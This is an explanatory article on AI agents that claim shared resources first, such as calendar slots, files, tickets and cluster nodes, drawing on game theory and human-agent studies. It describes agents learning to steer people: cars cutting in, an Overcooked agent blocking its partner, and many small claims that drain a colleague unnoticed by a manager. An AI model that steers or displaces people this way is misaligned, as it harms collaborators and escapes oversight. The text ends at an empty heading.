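# Preemptive claims by AI agents in workspaces shared with people

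## What does it mean to claim a shared resource first?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, usually with a language model choosing each step. Many agents now act in a *shared workspace*, a digital system such as a calendar, document store, issue tracker or computing cluster where people and agents work on the same resources. A *claim* is any act that marks a resource as taken, so that others either can no longer use it or understand that they should leave it alone. People routinely make claims in these systems, for example by booking a room or putting their name on a task.

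Agents also claim shared resources, often before any person has looked at them. *Preemption* here means claiming a resource before others who want it can act. An agent that preempts its human colleagues can save them a lot of work, but even without messaging them, it can also change what they are able or inclined to do.

### Agents at work in 2026

Most workplace AI used to answer one person at a time. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Tag, which puts an agent into channels in the workplace chat service Slack, where everyone in a channel can give it work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the agent can schedule tasks for itself and work on a project for hours or days, and an internal version creates 65% of the product team's code. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes it following conversations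 and deciding when to join in without being asked, based on context, memory and standing instructions. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, name Grok Bot and Slackbot as similar products. The agent they studied, deployed across more than 20 teams at a large technology company, could schedule meetings and file bug reports unprompted.

Calendar software has moved in the same direction, though some features only suggest times. According to Microsoft's *Scheduling with Copilot chat in classic Outlook for Windows* (2026), when a user asks for a meeting, Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, finds a time, books a room and sends the invitations. The trade outlet CMOtech reports that Copilot can also answer invitations, rebook rooms and block out focus time according to the user's preferences. The Gemini feature announced in Google's *Better time suggestions for meeting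 with your colleagues using Gemini* (2026) compares colleagues' working hours, time zones and existing conflicts, then suggests times. These suggestions are not claims, because the suggested times remain open to everyone else.

### Calendars

A claim on a calendar is an event, and its effect on other people depends largely on whether it is marked as busy time. *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)* (Desruisseaux, 2009) defines a standard format for exchanging events between calendar programs. Each event is either "opaque", which means it counts as busy when somebody searches for free time, or "transparent", which means it does not. Events are opaque by default, so a new booking removes the hour from everyone's searches unless its maker chooses otherwise. Colleagues can usually see that the hour is taken, but whether they can see what it is for depends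 on the owner's sharing settings.

Calendar software does not normally stop a second organiser from inviting someone who is already busy. But a meeting room that is already booked declines a second request immediately, according to Google's help page, and the second organiser gets an email about it. The booking on the room is a *lock*, a claim that the software enforces by refusing access to others. One calendar entry can therefore hold both a soft claim on the guests' time and a hard claim on the room.

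A *hold* is a weaker, provisional claim that its owner can still release, such as a tentative booking. Some software gives holds less weight than firm claims. According to Microsoft's description of the feature, Copilot can move a user's personal appointments and one-to-one meetings when the user accepts or creates a conflicting event, but only if the user's status for the new event is busy or out of office, not tentative.

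The organiser can undo a booking by deleting or moving it. A guest who declines frees only their own time. For rooms, a resource manager can also remove a booking without involving the organiser, and an administrator can turn on a rule that releases the room when all guests but one have declined.

It is harder to find out who or what made the booking. The 2009 standard includes a field that names another calendar user acting on the organiser's behalf, so an agent with its own account could appear there. In practice, though, when Copilot moves a one-to-one meeting, the other attendee receives an ordinary update, as if the owner had changed the time by hand. Microsoft acknowledges this and asks users for ideas for improving it.

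### Files

Checking out a shared file is the plainest example of a lock. Microsoft's *Check out or check in files in a document library* describes how this works in SharePoint, the company's document-storage system. Once someone checks a file out, nobody else can edit it until that person checks it back in or discards the changes. An icon appears beside the file's name, and anyone who hovers over the name can see who has the file.

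A user can make this claim almost by accident. Some administrators require check-out for a whole library, in which case, according to Microsoft's *Set up a library to require check out of files*, the system checks a file out to whoever selects "Edit". An agent that opened such a file to correct one date would lock out every other editor until it released the file. Microsoft warns that a long check-out can keep colleagues from doing their assigned tasks, and it calls prompt check-in "common courtesy". Colleagues depend largely on that courtesy, because the lock lasts until the holder ends it or an administrator forces a check-in. A colleague who wants the file back can write to the holder named beside it, but the message may go unread if the holder is an agent whose run has finished.

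Many shared documents have no lock, so several people can edit them at once. Microsoft advises against requiring check-out where people plan to work this way. In these documents, people claim a section by convention, for instance by leaving a note that they are rewriting it this afternoon.

### Issue trackers

An issue tracker is a list of faults and tasks, and each entry, or ticket, can carry the name of whoever is dealing with it. On GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, anyone with write access to a project can assign a ticket. Everyone who can open the ticket can see the assignment. It excludes nobody, since a ticket can have up to ten assignees. Its force comes from the way people react to it: they see a name and pick something else to work on. (Some task lists for agents are stricter. In the one that Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes, a file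 lock stops two agents from taking the same task.)

People can assign a ticket to Copilot, which then works on it alone, opens a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and asks for a review at the end. Removing Copilot from the ticket takes a click or two, but getting new information to it is harder. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* specifies that Copilot receives the title, description and comments that exist when the ticket is assigned, but does not see comments added to the ticket later. If a developer then writes "I was halfway through this" on the ticket, other people can read it but Copilot does not see it, so the developer has to comment on the pull request instead.

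Because assignment is only a signal, its absence is informative too. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who took over a team with a large backlog and used agents to work through it. Some agents read every item, worked out whether anybody was working on it, and scored each unowned item for complexity. Others wrote code changes for the items of low and medium complexity. People reviewed every decision at first and later only the difficult ones. This seems a sensible way to clear work that nobody had picked up, and most of the items were probably of that kind. Still, an agent can't tell a ticket that nobody is working on from one that a developer has been thinking about for a week without putting a name on it or mentioning it anywhere.

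### Computing clusters

On a computing cluster, a large pool of machines that many users share, a program called a scheduler assigns machines to users' jobs. With Slurm, a widely used scheduler, a user submits a job that requests a number of machines, or nodes, for a certain time. Slurm allocates the nodes if it can and otherwise queues the job. The allocation is the claim, and software enforces it. Depending on the request and the settings, the job may have its nodes to itself or share them with other jobs.

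These claims are unusually visible, because one command lists every job with the user's name, how long it has run and, if it is waiting, why. They are also temporary. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, shows a sample cluster whose main group of nodes allows jobs of up to 16 hours. Such an allocation is in practice a *lease*, a claim that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. The user can also give the nodes back early with a single cancel command.

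The guide's sample output shows one user getting in another's way. The main group has ten nodes, of which three are down. Mike's job holds two nodes and Joan's holds one, which leaves four idle. Phil has asked for six, so his job waits. Without Mike's job, six nodes would be free and Phil's could run. *Displacement* is this loss to someone who would otherwise have used the resource or done the task. Mike's claim on two nodes keeps Phil from using six for now, so the size of a claim doesn't reliably indicate how much displacement it causes.

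Slurm starts jobs on a cluster in order of priority, and the people who run the cluster decide what priority depends on, so the first job submitted does not always start first.

### Preemption in the computing sense

Anyone who works with clusters will know the word preemption with a different meaning, close to the opposite one. In SchedMD's *Preemption* it means stopping one or more low-priority jobs so that a high-priority job can run. The manual gives an example with five nodes, each busy with a small job. A user submits an urgent job that needs three nodes. Slurm suspends three of the running jobs, lets the urgent one finish, and then resumes them. The latecomer takes the resource from those who already hold it. (Slurm leaves this feature off by default.)

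When an agent makes a preemptive claim, the advantage goes to whoever comes first. The claim interrupts nothing, because the others have not started yet. It is easy to overlook partly because no suspended job appears in a list. An older legal use of the word is closer to this meaning. In the nineteenth-century United States, preemption was the right of settlers who had already built on public land to buy it at a minimum price, without bidding at auction as other buyers had to.

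### Mei, Omar and Thursday at 10:00

Suppose Mei and Omar work in the same team. Mei wants to demo her plan to four colleagues. Omar wants the same four people to review the plan, and they might reject it. Mei has asked her agent to set up the demo. The agent searches the calendars, finds that Thursday at 10:00 is the only hour when all four are free, and books it within seconds. Omar had meant to wait until after lunch to look for a time.

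Mei is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Omar is a *collaborator*, a person who shares the workspace and whom the agent's claims affect, whether or not the agent works for him. The four colleagues are also collaborators, because the agent has claimed their time on Thursday morning. Omar's displacement is the loss of the review he would have held in that hour, or at least its delay until he can find another.

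Nothing locks the four guests' time, so Omar can still send a competing invitation and let them choose, or ask Mei to give up the hour. Either way, he has to explain himself to someone, which the agent did not have to do. If he asks Gemini to suggest times instead, it will treat Thursday at 10:00 as a conflict. If the agent has also booked the only suitable room, his request for it will be declined automatically. Mei can easily delete the event, but giving up the hour is hard because she has no other free hour to move the meeting to.

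The agent in this story need not have had a bad motive. Its calendar entry would look the same whether it knew nothing about Omar's review or had read a chat in which Omar proposed one and hurried to make the entry.

Telling agents never to act first would have serious drawbacks. If an agent waited to hear from everyone who might want the hour, Mei would have to do the scheduling herself, and another meeting might take the hour in the meantime. Much of the backlog that Anthropic describes would presumably remain, and the company says that its most important agents are the ones that propose new work unprompted. Gemini offers a partial compromise by suggesting a time and leaving the booking to a person. This gives Mei a moment to remember Omar, but it doesn't help him if she books the hour anyway.

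Every claim on a shared resource narrows other people's choices, and an agent can make many claims before a colleague opens the calendar. This raises two questions: which claims should an agent be free to make before others have had a chance to act, and on what terms can those people get the resource back?

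## How does claiming first change what other people do?

Whether an agent should be free to claim something early depends on how the claim affects other people. It can take an option away from a colleague, or leave the option open but make it awkward to get back. It can show people a plan that they fit their own plans around. It can also make people think someone is dealing with a matter, so they stop dealing with it themselves. One booking can have several of these effects at once, even if the agent intends none of them, although training might teach it to intend them.

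### Four effects on colleagues

If an agent reserves the only room with a video link from 9:00 to 12:00, for a call that will probably end at 10:00, the room's calendar declines everyone else's requests for all three hours. This is the most direct effect of claiming first, because it blocks colleagues whether they are bold or shy, and even if they have never heard of the agent. An administrator could count the declined requests, but the count would understate the effect because most people who see that a room is busy never send a request.

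A meeting invitation changes what a colleague has to do to keep the hour, even though it doesn't block the time. Once it arrives, Omar can't simply use the hour as he likes; he has to decline, and perhaps give a reason. Qadri and colleagues, who studied an agent that scheduled meetings unprompted, report that even a proposed invitation creates a "social obligation" to reject it. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of protection in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), borrowing Walter Lippmann's image of a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. How well it protects an agent's booking depends on who wants the hour. A department head may readily decline many invitations, while someone in their first month will probably go to a meeting they don't need.

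Suppose an agent puts a product release on the team calendar for Tuesday. The tester reserves machines for Monday and the designer moves a day off. They do this because they want to be ready on the same day as everyone else, not because they have no choice or would be embarrassed to object. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of two people who have argued about where to meet for dinner. Once they agree on a place, both keep to it because neither wants to go somewhere else alone. A release date likewise gets harder to move with each person who adjusts to it. After a week it may be hard to change, even if the agent picked Tuesday for no particular reason.

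A claim can also lead people to leave a problem alone even though they still have permission to fix it, and this effect is the easiest to miss. According to Qadri and colleagues, people normally read an emoji reaction in a work chat as a sign that someone has taken care of the matter. The agent in their study could also react with emojis, an ability its developers gave it because emojis are brief. If such an agent puts a thumbs-up under "the login page is down again", an engineer who was about to look into it may go back to other work. That is useful if the agent is fixing the page, since the engineer would only be duplicating its work. But if the agent meant only that it had read the message, the page stays down because the engineer thinks it is being fixed.

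These effects need different remedies. Releasing the room at 10:00 gives colleagues back exactly what they lost, but releasing the Tuesday date a week later doesn't, because people have already rearranged their work around it.

### A booking that helps both people

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how an early claim can benefit even the person who chooses second. Suppose Mei and Omar need to meet, and each has to decide whether to come to the office on Thursday or Friday. Mei prefers Thursday and Omar prefers Friday, but both would rather meet on the day they like less than not meet. The table shows how much each of them values each outcome, with Mei's value first.

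| | Omar comes on Thursday | Omar comes on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Mei comes on Thursday | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Mei comes on Friday | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this structure the battle of the sexes, after a textbook example in which a couple want to spend an evening together but disagree about where to go.

If the two choose at the same time without talking, both coming on Thursday is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Both coming on Friday is another, and they can't tell from the table which one to expect. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each picks a day at random with specific odds.

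Those odds follow because a person will leave the choice to chance only if both days look equally good. Let p be the probability that Mei comes on Thursday. Omar expects 2p from coming on Thursday and 3(1 − p) from coming on Friday. These are equal when p is 3/5. The same calculation for Mei shows that Omar must come on Thursday with probability 2/5. They therefore meet on Thursday with probability 3/5 × 2/5, or 6/25, and on Friday with the same probability. They miss each other more than half the time. Each expects 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25, which is 1.2.

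If Mei's agent books Thursday where Omar can see it, Omar gets 2 by coming on Thursday and nothing by coming on Friday. He therefore comes on Thursday, and Mei gets 3. Omar would have preferred to go first and get 3, but he is still 0.8 better off than when they both guessed.

How much of this gain the agent caused depends on what would have happened without it. The figure of 1.2 applies when Mei and Omar cannot talk and have no habit to fall back on. If their team always meets on Thursdays, the booking adds nothing. If they can talk, they could toss a coin for the day and get 2.5 each on average, for a total of 5, the same as with the early booking. Compared with the coin toss, the early booking saves them a conversation and shifts half a point from Omar to Mei. That conversation is quick for two people on the same corridor, but it can take days among twelve people in four time zones, where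 early claims are probably most useful.

### A booking that wastes the hour

The same behaviour can do a lot of damage when the facts are different. In the earlier example, Mei and Omar both want the single free hour, Thursday at 10:00. Mei wants to give a demo, and Omar wants the same four colleagues to review the plan. But now the demo could run at any time, perhaps because Mei can show it to each guest separately, while the review needs all four together and fits nowhere else. The review is worth 5, and the demo is worth 1 whenever it takes place.

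If Omar gets the hour, the review goes ahead and the demo runs later, for a total of 6. If Mei's agent books the hour first, the demo goes ahead and the review never happens, for a total of 1. Mei gets 1 either way, so Omar loses 5 and she gains nothing from the booking, except perhaps an earlier demo.

In both examples the agent found a free time and booked it. The examples differ in how much each use is worth and whether it could be moved, which a calendar seldom records. Mei's agent could have learned from her that the demo was movable.

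The total of 1 also assumes that the booking isn't moved. Omar could ask Mei to move the demo, and she would presumably agree, since she loses nothing by moving it. But the entry is just labelled "Demo", so he doesn't know that. Suppose the effort and awkwardness of asking amount to a loss of 1 for him. The review is worth 5 to him, so it's worth asking if he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that she will agree. Most people would probably ask, and the early booking would then waste 1 instead of 5. The full loss occurs when Omar is too timid to ask, thinks the demo is fixed, or finds out too late.

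### Commitment

Being first can give someone an advantage even if bookings can be moved. Schelling's explanation is that a first move influences the other side when the person who makes it cannot easily take it back and the other side knows this. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer limits his own freedom to pay more by making an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who understands this can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

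By that standard, a calendar entry is a weak commitment. In the meeting game, suppose Mei's agent books Thursday, and Omar responds by booking Friday and then becomes unreachable. If Mei can still change her plans, she does better to come on Friday and get 2 than to come on Thursday and get nothing, so Omar wins even though her agent booked first. The advantage goes to whoever leaves the other with the last chance to avoid a result that is bad for both. Schelling took this idea from accident law, which calls it the "last clear chance". A driver who speeds up until it is too late to stop forces the other driver to give way, provided the other driver notices. Striking railway workers in Japan used the same tactic when they sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. They could no longer get out of the way quickly, so it was up to the train crews to stop.

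Handing a task to an agent can create a commitment of this kind. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator is in a strong position if the other side knows that the negotiator's instructions are hard to change. Someone known to be unreachable has a similar advantage, because no message can dissuade them. He was thinking of human messengers and company representatives, but the point also applies to the Copilot coding agent, which doesn't see comments that people add to a ticket after assigning it to the agent. A developer who knows this has to work around the agent or stop it. In practice the commitment is weak, because people can easily take the agent off the ticket.

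Commitments can also conflict. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer and a seller each mail a letter that binds them to a price before receiving the other's letter. The prices don't match, so there is no sale. Two agents could put Mei and Omar in the same position by making firm bookings for Thursday and Friday within the same second. A hold would be safer because either side could release it, but it would also give Mei less of an advantage.

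### What if Omar doesn't see the booking clearly?

A commitment also has to be visible, and game theorists have long argued about how visible. The argument began with Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), which found that the first mover loses the whole advantage if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable.

Suppose the calendar correctly shows Omar the day Mei has chosen 99% of the time, and he is completely sure that she will choose Friday. If the calendar shows Thursday, he assumes it is an error and comes on Friday anyway. Mei expects this, so she chooses Friday, and Omar's belief turns out to be correct. Both coming on Friday is an equilibrium again, although Mei moved first. If the calendar were perfectly reliable, this would not be a credible outcome, because Omar could not dismiss the entry.

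Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the result in general form. Apart from equilibria in which people choose at random, a game with a slightly unreliable signal has exactly the same equilibria as the game in which both players choose at once, as long as the second player always has a single best reply. The game they tested, which resembles Bagwell's own example, has only one equilibrium without random choice, and the first mover dislikes it, so the advantage of moving first disappears. Mei and Omar's game has two, so Thursday is still possible, but booking first no longer guarantees it.

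Other theorists objected to leaving out the random choices. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome the first mover wants, as long as errors are rare. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with several first movers and several followers. They found that, except in special cases of the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes expected under perfect observation stays approximately the same when errors are small.

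A similar problem arises if looking takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the first move takes even a little effort, both sides get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. If Omar is certain what the calendar will show, he has no reason to open it, so Mei's booking can't influence him. The first mover's advantage returns when the model allows for people who are not perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) restores it by letting the second mover decide how much effort to put into observing precisely. That game has a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

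Huck and Müller's experiment suggests that real people don't reason as Bagwell's argument requires. They split 120 economics students into three equal groups, and half of each group moved first. In one group, the second movers always learned the first mover's true choice. In the other two, they received a wrong report 1% or 10% of the time. Each group played five rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. If the second mover replied sensibly, a first mover earned 4.80 German marks by committing and 3.20 by not committing. A first mover who committed and met a refusal earned only 1.60.

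With perfect reports, 15 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 14 in the last. With 1% errors, the number rose from 13 to 19. With 10% errors, only 7 committed at first, roughly as Bagwell's result would predict, but 14 did by the fifth round. In another session with 10% errors, which ran for ten rounds, 9 of the 11 first movers committed in each of the last three. The second movers mostly acted as if the reports were correct, and the first movers learned to rely on this. In the groups with errors, second movers received 212 reports that the first mover had committed and went against only 16 of them.

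These were students playing an abstract game, and they learned the truth after every round, which rarely happens in an office. Still, most people have years of experience with calendars that are nearly always right, so they probably trust an entry at least as much as the students trusted a report. Small errors are unlikely to matter much. Colleagues who don't check the calendar are a bigger problem. If Omar looks at it once a week, he may not see a Thursday booking in time to plan around it.

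Even so, a move that nobody else sees can sometimes influence people. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues with the battle of the sexes game. When players chose at the same time, they ended up near the mixed equilibrium. When one player chose first, in secret, the pair tended to settle on that player's preferred outcome. *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* (Hammond, 2007) offers an explanation. Both players can work out what the first mover would say if a message were possible, and the only believable message is "I chose the option I prefer", so they act as if the first mover had sent it.

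At work, if Omar knows that Mei's agent books meetings at 6:00 every morning, he might assume that she has taken Thursday and plan around it without checking. But the evidence beyond coordination games is mixed. Capra and colleagues also ran two other games, and the order of moves changed behaviour in only one of them.

### The fait accompli

Mei's booking helps Omar in the meeting game because he wants to match it. When he wants the hour for something else, her booking is closer to a fait accompli in international politics. A state that makes a threat asks its opponent to give something up, while a state that uses a fait accompli takes it and leaves the opponent to accept the loss or escalate. In work published in 2017, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 cases in which a state obtained territory by coercion. According to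 the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his recent book, *Taking Territory*, finds that states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war.

Taking little makes sense if the other side will fight only when it would lose more by giving in than by fighting. The same applies to bookings. If objecting is as bad for Omar as losing 1 unit of value, he will let any claim pass that loses him less than that. Thirty claims that each lose him 0.9 units would take 27 units from him without a complaint. An agent could do this without any strategy, just by booking many small things quickly. A manager who judged the agent by the number of complaints would conclude that it was doing no harm.

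The comparison is limited because most bookings don't displace anyone, and Mei is not Omar's enemy. States also have no superior who can order one of them to give the land back, whereas Mei and Omar have a manager.

### When a manager can reverse the booking

If their manager, Priya, can move or delete any meeting, Mei's booking loses the irreversibility that made her commitment effective. Schelling saw this weakness in his own example. The seller of the house can offer the person who took the buyer's bet a small sum to call it off. That person would otherwise get nothing, since the house would sell for $16,000 and the bet would never pay out. The bet has only moved the bargaining to a third person, so it helps the buyer to the extent that this person is hard to reach. Likewise, the firmness of Mei's booking depends on how busy Priya is or how reluctant she is to step in.

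Omar also has more choices than the models include. He can accept the booking, work around it or appeal. Suppose the time and goodwill he would lose by appealing are worth 1.5 to him. In the meeting game, an appeal could at best get him Friday instead of Thursday, a gain of 1, so he doesn't appeal and the useful booking stands. When his review is at stake, he could gain 5, so if Mei has refused to move the demo, he appeals if he thinks the chance of success is above 30%. With these numbers, easy reversal undoes the harmful booking and leaves the helpful one in place, which is a fairly strong argument for letting agents book early and making their bookings easy to overturn. Easy reversal also weakens the incentive to rush, since Mei gains little from booking an hour she will have to give back.

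The argument assumes that Priya knows what the hour is worth to Mei and Omar, but she hears this from them, and both have a reason to exaggerate. When she can't tell who is right, the simplest decision is to leave the calendar as it is, particularly if four guests have already accepted. If she usually does that, booking first is an advantage again.

Reversal can also come too late. If Priya doesn't give Omar the hour until Wednesday evening, his four reviewers may not have time to read the plan. Some people never appeal because they don't know they have lost anything. For example, the engineer who saw a thumbs-up under the report about the login page has no booking to contest and doesn't know of any reason to complain.

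## Can an AI agent learn to steer people by acting first?

An agent is *steering* people when it makes a claim because of how they will respond to it. If it books Thursday at 10:00 only because the hour is free, any effect on Omar's review is an accident. An agent can find this tactic without being programmed to use it. In experiments since 2016, agents have found ways to change what people do by acting before them, first on simulated roads and later in games with human partners.

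### Cars that make drivers yield

Self-driving software traditionally predicted where other cars would go and then kept out of their way, which made for timid driving. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) took into account that other drivers react to what a car does. Its program first estimated from examples of human driving what drivers care about, such as keeping their distance from other cars. It then assumed that a driver would make the best reply to any move by the car, and looked for the move that would turn out best for the car after that reply. Sadigh calls this a leader-follower game in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. Mei and Omar play the same kind of game when her agent books Thursday where he can see it.

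The program produced tactics that nobody had written into it. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first, so an agent can also steer people by giving way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added a car that inches forward to find out whether the other driver will let it through. Tests with human drivers suggested that such moves change what people do.

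Anca Dragan, who worked on both projects, also helped write a criticism of cars that plan this way. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, point out that they have started to cut people off, because their goals include only their own safety and driving quality. The proposed remedy is a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver:

penalty = max(0, the driver's cost now − the driver's cost in the alternative)

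The car minimises its own cost plus this penalty multiplied by a weight. In simulations, a car that gave the penalty more weight left a bigger gap when it merged, and it merged behind the other driver if they were going fast enough. Adding the penalty also made the model's predictions significantly closer to how real drivers behaved in a public dataset, so people probably consider something like it when they drive.

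Choosing "the alternative" is difficult. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the driver could have turned at once, so a courteous car slows down. Under the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the penalty is zero and the car goes first.

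Measuring displacement requires the same choice of baseline. Omar has lost his hour if the baseline is a calendar that Mei's agent never touches, but he has lost nothing if it is the agent's usual practice of booking every free slot at 6:00 each morning. Using the agent's usual behavior as the baseline would excuse almost any habit, which seems a good reason not to use it for agents that book things routinely.

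### Guidance through movement

A car in front of another leaves the driver behind it little choice. An agent can also steer people with gentler moves, and they may feel freer than if it had told them what to do. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested this with 100 adults in Japan, later excluding three for failing simple checks. Each participant worked with an agent to trap one of two targets in a maze. The participant and agent had to close in from opposite sides, and it was hard for the participant to see which target the pair could catch.

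Each participant played five mazes with each of three agents. One agent guessed which target the person wanted and helped with that. Another openly pointed out the best target. The third gave implicit guidance by moving in a way that let the person work out its target, even if this required a detour. Participants caught the best target about as often with implicit guidance as with open guidance, and far less often with the agent that only helped. But they rated themselves as feeling more in charge with the implicit agent than with the open one.

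This could be good news, since people got better results without feeling ordered about. It also means asking people whether they felt free is a poor test of whether an agent steered them. Both guiding agents tried to lead the person to a target the agent had picked. Participants also reported understanding the agent's aim no better with either guiding agent than with the one that only helped. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not have recognised the guidance as the agent's intention.

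This kind of guidance works only if people can infer the agent's goal from its moves, and often they can't. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, showed people the path of an agent heading for one of two goals. When the agent wasn't trying to make its goal obvious, people guessed it correctly only 55% to 60% of the time. Training the agent to do so raised their accuracy considerably.

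In the main experiment, 400 people were each paired with one of five agents and had to reach the same type of goal as their partner without talking. The agent that planned around what people would infer from its moves did best. Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fire that takes both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out. The agent heads for the hydrant, even though it is the tool nearest the person, because it expects the person to notice and fetch the extinguisher. Preempting the person in this way helps both of them, since the pair finishes sooner.

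### A plate on the counter

The cars and the maze agent relied on a formula for how a roughly sensible person responds. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent could learn to steer people who play badly using only recordings of two people playing together, without practising on people or in a simulator.

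The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players in a small kitchen put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They share one score. In the first study, the training data included 20 recordings of ordinary play, each 1,200 time steps long. In five more recordings, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know about this reward, so they had trouble predicting what their partner would do.

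The researchers then changed the goal. In one kitchen, soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in the other, if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the points in the old recordings under the new rules instead of recording new games.

In the first kitchen the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk off to fetch ingredients. In one game the partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found that nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, although some people had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and others had picked up plates that happened to be close.

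Training can join such fragments because it gives every action a value. This value is the points the action earns immediately plus 0.99 times the expected value of playing on from the situation it leads to. Suppose a player in one recording picks up a nearby plate and delivers soup 20 steps later for 10 points. Having a plate beside that player is then worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. In another recording, someone puts a plate down near their partner, but this earns no points. Training still gives that action a value of about 8.1, because it leads to the situation valued at 8.2 in the first recording. No two situations in the recordings match exactly, so a neural network estimates the values and treats similar situations alike. The method also lowers the value of actions that are rare in the recordings, so that the agent doesn't risk untested moves.

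In this study the agent had no separate model of what its partner was thinking. It put the plate down because people in the recordings tended to pick up nearby plates. The action would have had little value if people had ignored the plates. An agent can therefore steer people without anything resembling a plan to manipulate them.

Ten people played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of kitchen and training method. The agent scored higher on average than agents that copied the recorded players, agents that copied only the ten best recordings, and an agent trained in a simulator with many artificial partners. Pairs also earned far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that coordination improved. Some of that rise was probably inevitable, because the first soup takes time to cook.

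### Blocking the onions

A plate on the counter gives the partner an extra option without removing any. The second study came closer to a claim because it used two kitchens where players could block each other. Tomato soup again counted double. The researchers recorded 20 games in each kitchen. The player in the agent's position knew about the bonus, while the partner knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence the partner, so the recordings may well include blocking. The agent's blocking is therefore weaker evidence of invention than its use of the plate.

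The agent had to learn when to stop guarding the onions, because it couldn't cook while guarding them. Hong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress the last four situations in the game into eight numbers and predict the partner's next action from them. The agent used these numbers as a rough estimate of its partner's strategy when choosing its own moves. In an example game, it blocked the way to the onions while its partner was heading there, then went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

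This agent scored higher with people than one that saw only the current situation. It also beat one that received the recent history without being trained to predict the partner.

The agent scored higher with human partners because it changed what those people did, not because it was a better cook. Hong and colleagues checked this by pairing all the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever anyone else did. With that partner, the agents all scored about the same. This result is the best evidence in the paper that the agent steered people.

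The same ten people took part in both studies, so the results may not hold for everyone. The games were also too short to show whether anyone would still avoid onions the next day.

### Would people choose such a partner?

People may not enjoy being on a team even if it scores well. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 287 people played a game where a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Clicking on a target marks it as the one the player is chasing. Each person played three-minute rounds with two of five agents and then chose the one they preferred. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the one they compared it with, when up to 5 or up to 15 targets were available at once.

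| Agent | How it chooses targets | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person has marked | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but keeps to the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but takes the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

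The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself, and its partners scored the fewest. When targets were scarce, its teams did best overall, with Omit's teams close behind. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Respecting people's marks therefore lowered the team's score very little. One participant praised an agent because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

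The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted which agent people preferred much better than either score did alone. People liked agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind more than getting ahead. When targets were scarce, people also came to dislike agents that took targets the person had already marked.

A mark in this game is a claim, so Omit shows the benefit of respecting claims that people have already made. Preemption mostly concerns things that nobody has marked yet. An agent could leave every marked target alone but take all the others within seconds, leaving its partner with almost nothing to do. The preference for similar scores suggests that people would resent this too. Leaving them the best work doesn't always help, since the Bottom-Feeder was popular when targets were scarce but not when they were plentiful.

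### What language models do with a tie

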